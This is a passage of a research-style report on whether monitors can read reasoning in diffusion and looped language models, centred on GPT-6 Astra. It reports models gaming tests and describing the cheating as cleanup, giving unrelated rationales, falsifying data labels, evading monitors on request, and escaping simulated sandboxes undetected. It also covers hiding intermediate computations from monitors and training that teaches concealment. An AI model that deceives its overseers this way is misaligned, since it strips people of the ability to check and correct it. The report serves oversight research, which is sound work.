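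People can read the tokens on the canvas, but the vector is a long list of numbers, so the model's opaque depth depends on whether people can interpret the vector. If they can't, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues put its upper bound at 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. If they can, every step ends at a readable point and the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger ratio assumes the maximum number of steps, and would be very roughly eight to ten at the 12 to 16 steps the model typically uses. A long reply doesn't raise any of these figures, because finished canvases pass on only their text.

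### What the vector carries

To find out what the model needs from the vector, Engels and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every step and position, and spread the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, competition maths and graduate-level science questions when they kept the top eight tokens, or when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03 (at most 33 at once). Stricter cutoffs tended to lower the scores.

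These are averages over benchmarks, and there could be individual problems on which the discarded part mattered. The surviving tokens could also be meaningless to a reader, so the team checked what they were. They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted a token as explained in any of these cases:

- It was the token that ended up in that position.
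- It ended up somewhere within ten positions.
- It was close in meaning to one of those tokens, which in practice meant being among the 50 nearest in the embedding table.

With the 0.03 cut-off, these categories accounted for more than 85% of tokens even in the first few steps. A token picked uniformly at random from the 262,000 in the vocabulary would fit them less than 1% of the time, though common words would fit by chance more often. So in most cases, the vector holds early guesses about the words the reader eventually sees.

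The results from the top-eight rule were harder to interpret. Late in the process, the network puts nearly all the probability on one token, and the other seven are arbitrary and match nothing. They are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that the model uses them to carry information. The 0.03 cut-off is better evidence because it removes these leftover tokens and performance holds up.

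A follow-up in August 2026 tested whether the model could work with only the most likely token. At first it often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The problem largely went away when the researchers used a gentler sampler, with 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and an entropy limit of 0.02. They concluded that the earlier losses came mostly from the sampler rather than from missing information. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives some support for this, since a partly trained version of the model fell into similar loops at 48 steps with its vectors intact. But an airline that chose the model for its speed would keep the fast sampler, where the runner-up tokens still seem to help.

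In the follow-up, the researchers also looked for tasks in which the runner-up tokens take part in the reasoning. In one task, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it answered G and J. Partway through, the researchers raised the probability of H in the first position while leaving G in the lead, and one step later the second answer switched from J to K. When they raised several letters at once, the probabilities of the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict. The model was, in effect, adding three to several candidates in parallel. It didn't do this for multiplication or absolute values, perhaps because moving along the alphabet is a much simpler operation on the embeddings.

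The model sometimes uses runner-up tokens without any interference. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, it first filled the canvas with a phrase about falling leaves, while "All for one and one for all" slowly gained probability in the vector and then replaced it. Removing the second phrase's probability from the vector could prevent the switch, so the vector was part of the computation. Someone would have to read the probabilities as well as the canvas to see the switch begin, but they could follow it because the candidates were ordinary words.

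### How well monitors do

Engels and colleagues then tested DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 with the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Some tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's reasoning. Others set problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them. In other tasks, the result shows how the model behaved. For example, if the tests for an impossible coding task pass, the model must have cheated.

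The two models scored about the same, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public cheating dataset, so a monitor had nothing to catch there. The team also left out five datasets because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the changed prompt. The result is therefore good evidence about whether a monitor can follow ordinary reasoning, but it provides little evidence about misconduct, which an operator would care about most.

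DiffusionGemma was at a disadvantage because it wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on all of these tests, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring works better when models write more. A tie is therefore a fairly strong result. However, the answers ran over many canvases, and the model has to pass everything between canvases as text, just as an ordinary model does. Reasoning that fits on one canvas of 256 tokens could be harder to monitor, but nobody has tested this. Much of the reasoning at a refunds desk would fit on one canvas.

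Tools for reading activations also seem to work after the change of design. The August follow-up trained probes for 56 concepts on Gemma 4 and applied them to DiffusionGemma without retraining, and they largely worked. So did *steering*, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to push the output towards, for example, a happier tone. Both worked even though the two models' activations had diverged considerably, especially in the later layers. An operator who moved from one model to the other could probably keep its probes, but would be wise to recheck each one.

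### Understanding the steps without the algorithm

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. *Variable transparency* is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state. *Algorithmic transparency* is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma does well on variable transparency but less well on algorithmic transparency.

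In an ordinary model, earlier tokens can influence later ones but never the reverse, so word order helps show what influenced what. Word order is not a reliable guide with a diffusion model, which can revise earlier text on its canvas after writing later text. In one case, the team asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its top guess was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of the two endpoints further down the canvas, then went back and changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the finished text would reasonably but wrongly assume that the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

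DiffusionGemma plans in other ways that the final text doesn't show. When it was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it marked nearly every position after 55 as empty within one step, before it had settled on the words. The finished reply was 50 tokens long. When it writes code, it tends to settle the main logic first and then fill in the variables above it. These patterns are harmless and easy to see in the saved steps.

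A number puzzle gives more reason for concern. DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often put the digit 3 on the canvas, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text didn't contain a digit that the calculation depended on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary model, can't do this task without written reasoning. A refund agent could in principle do something similar, such as writing a remark about the passenger, basing the rest of the reply on it and then overwriting it. A monitor that read only finished canvases would miss the remark. DiffusionGemma hasn't been observed doing anything like this.

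The August follow-up found a related problem in replies that put the reasoning before the answer. The researchers replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed through every step, and counted how often the answer changed. On easy questions, the answer seldom changed, and it had usually settled before the reasoning did, even though the reply reads as if the reasoning led to the answer. On harder questions, the answer changed more often and settled only after the reasoning.

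Ordinary models can also produce reasoning that justifies an answer already settled on, and the order of their text hides this. With a diffusion model, an operator that saved every step could look up which part settled first, so for some purposes DiffusionGemma could be easier to investigate. But at the usual number of steps, the saved steps would take up at least 12 times as much space as the reply, and Engels and colleagues warn that feeding them to a monitor would be considerably more expensive. An operator that bought the model to save time and money may not want to pay for that.

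### Running one looped model at several depths

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 differ in training as well as design, so it is hard to attribute any difference between them to design. Ouro permits a cleaner test because an operator can change the number of loops without changing the weights. Increasing the loops from the default four to eight doubles the effective depth, to 192 layers for the 1.4B model and 384 for the 2.6B model.

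Wang and colleagues used eight sets of questions. In five of them (logic, science, engineering, health and safety), the prompt contains the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (law, knowledge and preferences), it contains a condition that ought to affect the answer. The score compares how often a monitor flags the model's reliance on this cue with how often it should, at a minimum:

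TE = P(correct | cue) − P(correct | no cue)

R = TE / P(correct | cue)

score = min( P(flagged | cue, correct) / R , 1 )

TE is the improvement that the cue brings, and R is the smallest share of the correct answers that must be due to it.

The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues partly address this by repeating the logic task with two other monitors, and all three agreed on more than 90% of cases. The team also ran each version of a question only four times, so a cue that made no difference could appear to help, by luck, up to 36% of the time. But the comparison includes only questions where the cue appeared to help at four, six and eight loops, and a useless cue would pass all three checks at most about 5% of the time.

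The next table gives average scores, in per cent, for a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, when the prompt asked the model not to mention the cue.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
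| Safety | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Law | 93.2 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 92.2 | 89.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Preferences | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 97.2 |

The smaller model's scores fell sharply on logic and science, and less on engineering. The larger model's scores on these three tasks fell less, and all three had been higher at six loops than at four. Scores on the other five tasks didn't fall consistently, and the smaller model's health score rose by 20 points. The logic task had only 50 questions before the filter removed some, so its 36-point drop is only a rough estimate.

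Worse task performance and shorter outputs don't fit as explanations for the change in score. The smaller model's average success rate was 67% at both four and eight loops, and its average output grew from 3,745 tokens to 4,177. Across all tasks, both models and two different requests for concealment, changes in the score didn't correlate significantly with changes in success or length. With 32 data points, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

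The models treated the cue differently as the number of loops changed. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops referred to the user's guess 22 times in its reasoning. With six loops, it referred to the guess 6 times and treated it as a check on its own work. With eight loops, it did not mention the guess and gave the same answer.

### Why more loops might matter

The results only weakly support the conclusion that the extra loops moved reasoning out of the text and into the activations. On the logic task, the smaller model still wrote more than 10,000 tokens per question at eight loops. Using an answer that is already in the prompt takes hardly any serial steps, so the architecture didn't require the model to mention it even at four loops.

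The deeper model may instead have been better at following the request. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) distinguishes how much a model can do without a chain of thought from how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. Ouro's weights were the same at every depth, so a change in control would have to come from the extra computation alone. That seems possible, but Wang and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism.

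Following the request can't fully explain the drop in science scores, because they also fell without a request, from 49.5% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 66.2% to 50.0% for the larger one. Averaged over all eight tasks, scores without a request barely changed (71.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and 72.2% to 71.9% for the larger one). Most of the effect therefore appears with the request, though science is a clear exception.

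A monitor's score also depends on which parts of the output it reads. At four loops, monitors scored 77.9% on logic whether they read only the smaller model's reasoning or its final answer as well. At eight loops, the score fell to 41.8% with the reasoning alone and 59.7% with both, so including the answer roughly halved the drop.

In some cases, the final answers became less informative with more loops while the reasoning did not. On the law task, with no request to hide anything, a monitor that saw only the smaller model's answers scored 93.5% at four loops and 31.8% at eight, while one that read the reasoning scored above 99% at both depths. The answer-only score did not drop this way for the larger model. For the airline, this would mean that investigators could still find out which condition decided a refund, but the passenger, who sees only the reply, could no longer tell.

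### Looped models against ordinary ones

Ouro shows how adding loops affects a looped model, but it can't show whether looped models are worse than ordinary ones. To test that, Wang and colleagues compared the two-loop Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. When the prompt didn't ask for concealment, Nanbeige averaged 81.4%, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.1% to 76.9%. When the prompt asked the model to leave out the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and only one ordinary model did better, at 79.3%.

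This comparison is much noisier, because the seven models differ in their data, training and abilities. Under the request for concealment, the ordinary models' logic scores alone ranged from 34.6% to 74.5%, a wider spread than the drop from doubling Ouro's loops. At this scale, at least, a buyer would learn more from testing the particular model than from asking whether it has loops. Nanbeige also has only two loops, so it wouldn't show the effect if looping starts to lower scores somewhere between four and eight.

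### What small models can show about large ones

The reassuring results come from models that we would expect to be readable. DiffusionGemma inherited its weights from a model that learned to write human text, and its self-conditioning vector is by construction a mixture of word embeddings. Its training for speed may also have helped, because it reduces entropy, which brings the mixture closer to a single word. Engels and colleagues warn that this readability may not carry over to a model with a different design, a larger canvas or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. Such a model could have a real depth ratio of 28.6. Some small models already pass on vectors that can't clearly be read as mixtures of words, although so far they don't perform better than ordinary models.

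The main difficulty with looped models is finding one worth testing. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes Huginn as the deepest looped model in the research literature. But when Wang and colleagues tried it on school maths problems, it rarely made meaningful use of the cue and didn't reliably follow instructions, so its score would have meant little. They knew of only one open family, Ouro, that could reason well and run at different depths. They also had to leave out coding and agent tasks, where an operator would most need monitoring, because these were too hard for the available looped models.

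Very small models can also make a method look better than it is. If written reasoning becomes less useful, an obvious substitute is to train a probe on the activations at every loop. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, tried this on a looped model with 2.3 million parameters, about 600 times smaller than the smaller Ouro. The task leaked information about the reward into the input, and the probes classified the activations perfectly at every loop. But probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embeddings alone were also perfect. The probes were most likely detecting information already present in the input, so their accuracy is not evidence that probes can read reasoning in the loops.

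The Ouro study shows that doubling a small model's loops, with the weights fixed, can make its chain of thought less useful to a monitor, so developers of larger looped models can't assume this won't happen in theirs. The lack of a gap between Nanbeige and ordinary models is weaker evidence about large models, because small models can do little reasoning without writing it down and so have less to leave out.

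OpenAI found that models with lower *perplexity*, which predict text better, also reason better without a chain of thought, and it expects monitoring to become harder as models scale up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong writer draganover (2026) gathers evidence for the same relationship and argues that looping can add to the effect. A company that trains a large looped model combines scale with looping, and no open looped model is large enough to show their joint effect.

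## Why did GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning tell monitors less?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that reportedly loops some of its layers. No open looped model matches its scale. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't think looping is the reason. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning.

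### How much less monitors could tell

OpenAI used the same suite of tests that Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The score is the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of the other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

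| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

The last row matters most in practice because OpenAI's production monitor reads everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the chain of thought was still useful.

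Most of the gap in the first row comes from Astra writing less. At the medium effort setting, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing, and it scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests. This meant comparing Astra at a higher effort setting with Sol at a lower one, so an operator could probably recover some of the lost monitorability by paying for more reasoning.

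Longer reasoning didn't close the gap on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one where a health query includes the patient's own opinion. In both, the change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers over many runs, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. An airline's AI agent that did this might refuse refunds more often to passengers who sound unsure of their rights, and cite the fare rules every time. Each chain of thought would look fine on its own, so the airline would have to compare many cases to find the pattern.

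Astra's wording also made a small difference. In a coding task that can be passed only by cheating, it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this wording was necessarily deliberate.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Each task adds an instruction to an exam question, such as to reason only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra also got past monitors that read only its reasoning more often than Sol did when OpenAI told it to evade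 monitoring, and in one test when OpenAI merely mentioned a monitor.

Controllability is a rough guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and six monitoring tests and found that the relationship depends on the kind of instruction and the test.

### What did not get worse

The higher score for monitors that read only actions partly reflects a real improvement. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On some other tests, the score rose because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. Actions are less informative when a model underperforms on purpose, because the result looks the same as a genuine failure.

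Astra also did better than Sol on most measures of alignment. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had both models continue each one in simulation, and used a monitor to check the results. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

Those counts come from a monitor, so a model that is harder to monitor could look better aligned without behaving any better. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be only 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. That gap seems too large, because this kind of misbehaviour, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, would show up in the tool calls.

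Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. This result depends less on reading the models' reasoning. But in 41% of samples at one high effort setting, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

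### Reasoning that no longer needs text

The simplest explanation for the shorter chains of thought is that Astra needs them less. The UK's AISI tested this by giving models competition maths problems to solve without written reasoning. Its measure, the *no-CoT time horizon*, is how long a person would need to solve a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In OpenAI's system card, AISI puts Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times Sol's 3.6 minutes.

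AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be inflated because some of the problems may have been in its training data, which could have let it recall answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the tests.

A separate estimate covers many more kinds of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks, 31 of them with short answers, and fits a curve to the success rates on the short ones. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs and t₅₀ is the horizon:

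P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/t₅₀)ᵏ)

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit the curve well. With the real data alone, the horizon was 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 18.7 minutes, with k about 0.55. On that curve, Astra solves 80% of problems that take a person a minute and a half. When they instead dropped the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the horizon was 9.2 minutes. They think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, and the team's earlier median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

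The estimate is imprecise, since changing one assumption can move it from 19 minutes to 2.5 hours. The raw scores are better evidence. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of the competition maths problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, compared with 1%. Contamination of a single maths set couldn't explain gains this broad, although many of the benchmarks are public and some of the others could be contaminated too.

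The same researchers found that adding 500 meaningless counting tokens ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the prompt raised Astra's maths score by about 12 percentage points. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, though it doesn't add serial depth. A chain of thought could help the model in the same way without giving a monitor any information, so a monitor can't judge from its length how much of the model's reasoning it contains.

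Greater ability to reason without text could also explain the rise in controllability. A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem will struggle if it has to write that reasoning in lowercase and without certain words, while one that has mostly solved the problem already can write whatever the instruction asks for. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together, but this is only weak evidence of a causal link, because nearly everything improves from one generation of models to the next. Greater ability to reason without text also does not explain why Astra sometimes left out what had influenced it when it did write at length.

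### The dispute over recurrent depth

Just before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes".

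Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

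Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure about depth but pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces Greenblatt's questions:

- Could OpenAI cheaply deploy the same model at a much greater depth, and would it perform better?
- Is Astra's ability to reason opaquely a large jump, or above the trend?
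- Does the design make it natural to scale up depth in future training runs?

The time horizons suggest that the answer to the second question is yes. In a post quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Greenblatt wrote, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." Redwood and OpenAI had started out on the same side. Pachocki and Redwood researchers helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which had roughly forty authors and asked developers to measure monitorability and report it in their system cards. OpenAI's card reports it in unusual detail.

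Raschka thinks the alarm about looping was overdone because loops, like extra layers, don't suppress the visible chain of thought, and a larger model could also need less written reasoning. This is a good reply to the claim that loops hide text the model would otherwise have written. But it doesn't establish whether Astra needs less text because of the computation that loops add.

A rough calculation suggests that it could be. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, earlier experiments on open models found that the no-CoT horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, which would require

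1.3³·¹ ≈ 2.3

times as many layers. Pachocki's statement allows for this. If Sol had 0.8 times GPT-4's depth and Astra had 1.8 times, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, and Astra would be 2.25 times as deep as Sol.

The rule is shaky, though. The researchers behind it warn of confounding factors, and deeper models usually have more parameters. Running the same layers again also probably helps less than adding new ones. The calculation therefore shows only that a limit of twice GPT-4's depth is too loose to rule out looping as the cause of the jump. Geoffrey Irving, who has put the question to specialists in circuit complexity, makes a similar general point that a limit on depth gives real assurance only if it is very low.

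The detailed task scores don't settle the question either. Astra gained most on tasks that need several dependent steps, which extra depth should help with, but better pretraining could also help by teaching a model of the same depth to use its layers more efficiently.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in *controllability*, but it doesn't say the same of the ability to reason without text, where added depth should matter most. Pachocki's statement is broader, but it concerns the general trend and came without published measurements. Doubling the loops in the Ouro experiments lowered monitors' scores on some tasks with the weights unchanged, which gives some reason for caution.

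### Training data and reinforcement learning

OpenAI says it changed the composition of Astra's pretraining data to improve alignment, and such a change could also affect how a model writes its reasoning. Recent web text contains much discussion of AI companies reading chains of thought, and a model trained on it might learn to write its reasoning as if for an audience. There is little evidence for this explanation. Astra's reaction to the mention of a monitor fits it, but fits several others equally well.

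In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability rises with model size but falls quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Astra's controllability, however, rose during reinforcement learning. Greater capability alone doesn't explain this reversal, because the earlier models also became more capable during post-training. Either the training had changed, or Astra responded to it differently.

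OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that its graders didn't reward or punish the content of the reasoning. But pressure can also be indirect, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several known routes, including graders that see the reasoning by accident. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so a habit rewarded in the answer can spread to the reasoning. For example, graders that reward a confident, well-justified refusal could teach an airline's agent to write confident justifications in its chain of thought too. That would explain Astra's independent-looking reasons better than added depth does, but it hasn't been shown to be the cause.

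### OpenAI's study of causes

In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examines these influences together. Jeffrey Wang and other OpenAI researchers measured how four things a developer can change affect two proxies for monitorability.

| What changes | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base models with lower perplexity reason better without text |
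| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

A *base model* is the model after pretraining and before any further training. Its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options each time.

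These results help make sense of the system card, in which OpenAI attributes the shorter reasoning to a reduced "propensity and necessity" to verbalise. Better pretraining and some architectural changes make verbalising less necessary. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could affect a model's propensity to verbalise, because they change what it can do with its text. The rival explanations for Astra could therefore all be partly right.

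The pretraining result is the most uncomfortable for developers. They can choose not to add loops and can keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. But lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, and a company that gave it up would lose much of the progress it trains models for. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but still expect monitoring to get harder.

### The same trend in other models

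*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026), which draws on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, suggests that Astra is part of a wider trend. That would make a decision specific to OpenAI a less likely explanation.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that Astra's horizon without written reasoning was about 40 minutes. This was somewhat above the September estimate, and no earlier model that AISI tested had exceeded about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits that finding to explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

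AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so less than 15% of the time. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

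In OpenAI's suite, Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but in AISI's test, monitoring actions alone gave less protection against recent models than against older ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks and models. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that monitoring actions will make up for less informative reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

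The results for Mythos show that oversight is weakening at more than one company. They can't rule out looping as a contributing cause in Astra, because models from different companies could become harder to monitor for different reasons, such as architecture in one and training in another.

### What it would take to separate the causes

Comparing Astra with Sol shows the total change in monitorability. At least four things could have contributed to it, and they may have strengthened one another. More tests on the two finished models would only measure the total more precisely. To separate the effects, researchers need *ablations*, in which they change one component and keep the rest fixed.

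- To measure the effect of looping, OpenAI could run Astra with different numbers of loops, as Wang and colleagues did with Ouro. A model may work badly at a loop count it didn't train for, so training a smaller pair of models, one with loops and one without, would be a cleaner test.
- To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, it could test saved versions of the model from before, during and after that stage. OpenAI has tracked controllability over training in this way.
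- To measure the effect of the data, it could train small models on the old and new mixtures with everything else the same.

All of these need weights, training data or architectural details that only OpenAI has. Outside evaluators had much less to work with. AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. A setting that turns the reasoning off would make unwritten reasoning easier to study from outside, but OpenAI has no plans to offer one.

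A more modest disclosure might help. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. If a looped model could do much more without written reasoning than other models of equal perplexity, its architecture would be a likely reason. But looping may also lower perplexity. In that case, part of looping's effect would look like an effect of pretraining, and even a model exactly on the trend could get some of its ability from looping.

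*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that knowing monitorability has degraded is useful even when nobody can isolate the reason. For example, the airline could respond to Astra's scores by checking refund decisions against the booking records, whichever explanation is right.

The cause matters more for predicting the next model. Developers could agree to limit looping if it caused most of the decline. If better pretraining was the main cause, the decline will probably continue with each stronger model, whatever its architecture. The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring has "no good substitute now". OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside its training.

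## How does training change what can be read from a model?

A chain of thought is readable mainly because of pretraining. To predict human text, a model has to learn to use words roughly as people do, and it uses them the same way when it later begins to reason in writing. The architecture doesn't give words fixed meanings, so a model that learned from rewards alone could use "refund" to mean "carry the one". Later stages of training start from the ordinary meanings, but they can reward the model for departing from them or for leaving out parts of its reasoning.

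*Monitorability Is Trainable* treats the chain of thought as another internal representation, which the model learns because it helps produce a good output. A monitor uses the same text to predict some property of that output. This works when training the model to produce good outputs happens to preserve the information the monitor needs. For example, if an airline rewards its agent for settling refund cases correctly, the agent has a reason to write down the fare class but no reason to write down that a passenger seems unlikely to complain.

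### Fine-tuning and distillation

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. In *distillation*, another model writes the examples, often including the reasoning. The new model copies the old one's habits, including what it tends to leave out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a flaw in one model's reasoning could pass to its successors and be very hard for staff to trace. A reader replied that the copying might do harm even when the earlier model was fine, by training the new one to produce reasoning that looks nice. Neither the review nor the reply included measurements. OpenAI later found that model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought, which makes the worry more plausible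 but doesn't show that a particular omission was copied.

Developers can also lower monitorability without training on examples of reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, one test model learned to reason less informatively by generalising from synthetic documents.

### Grading the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version gives attempt i the advantage

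Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its reward and G is the number of attempts. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt accordingly, and this includes the tokens of the chain of thought. The reward therefore shapes the reasoning even if the grader never sees it.

Training puts more direct pressure on a model's chain of thought if the grader sees it. Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought can learn to hide misbehaviour from that monitor. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

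Penalizing a model for long reasoning is one way of grading its reasoning, and developers have an obvious commercial motive to do it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* applied such a penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it, and the score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. After 200 training steps, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad knowledge test. The losses were modest, and the training run was short. The drop was largest on the science questions, which were also the most similar to the training questions.

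### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some graders in its reinforcement learning read models' chains of thought. It found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the *trajectories*, or complete attempts at a task. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

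OpenAI then looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
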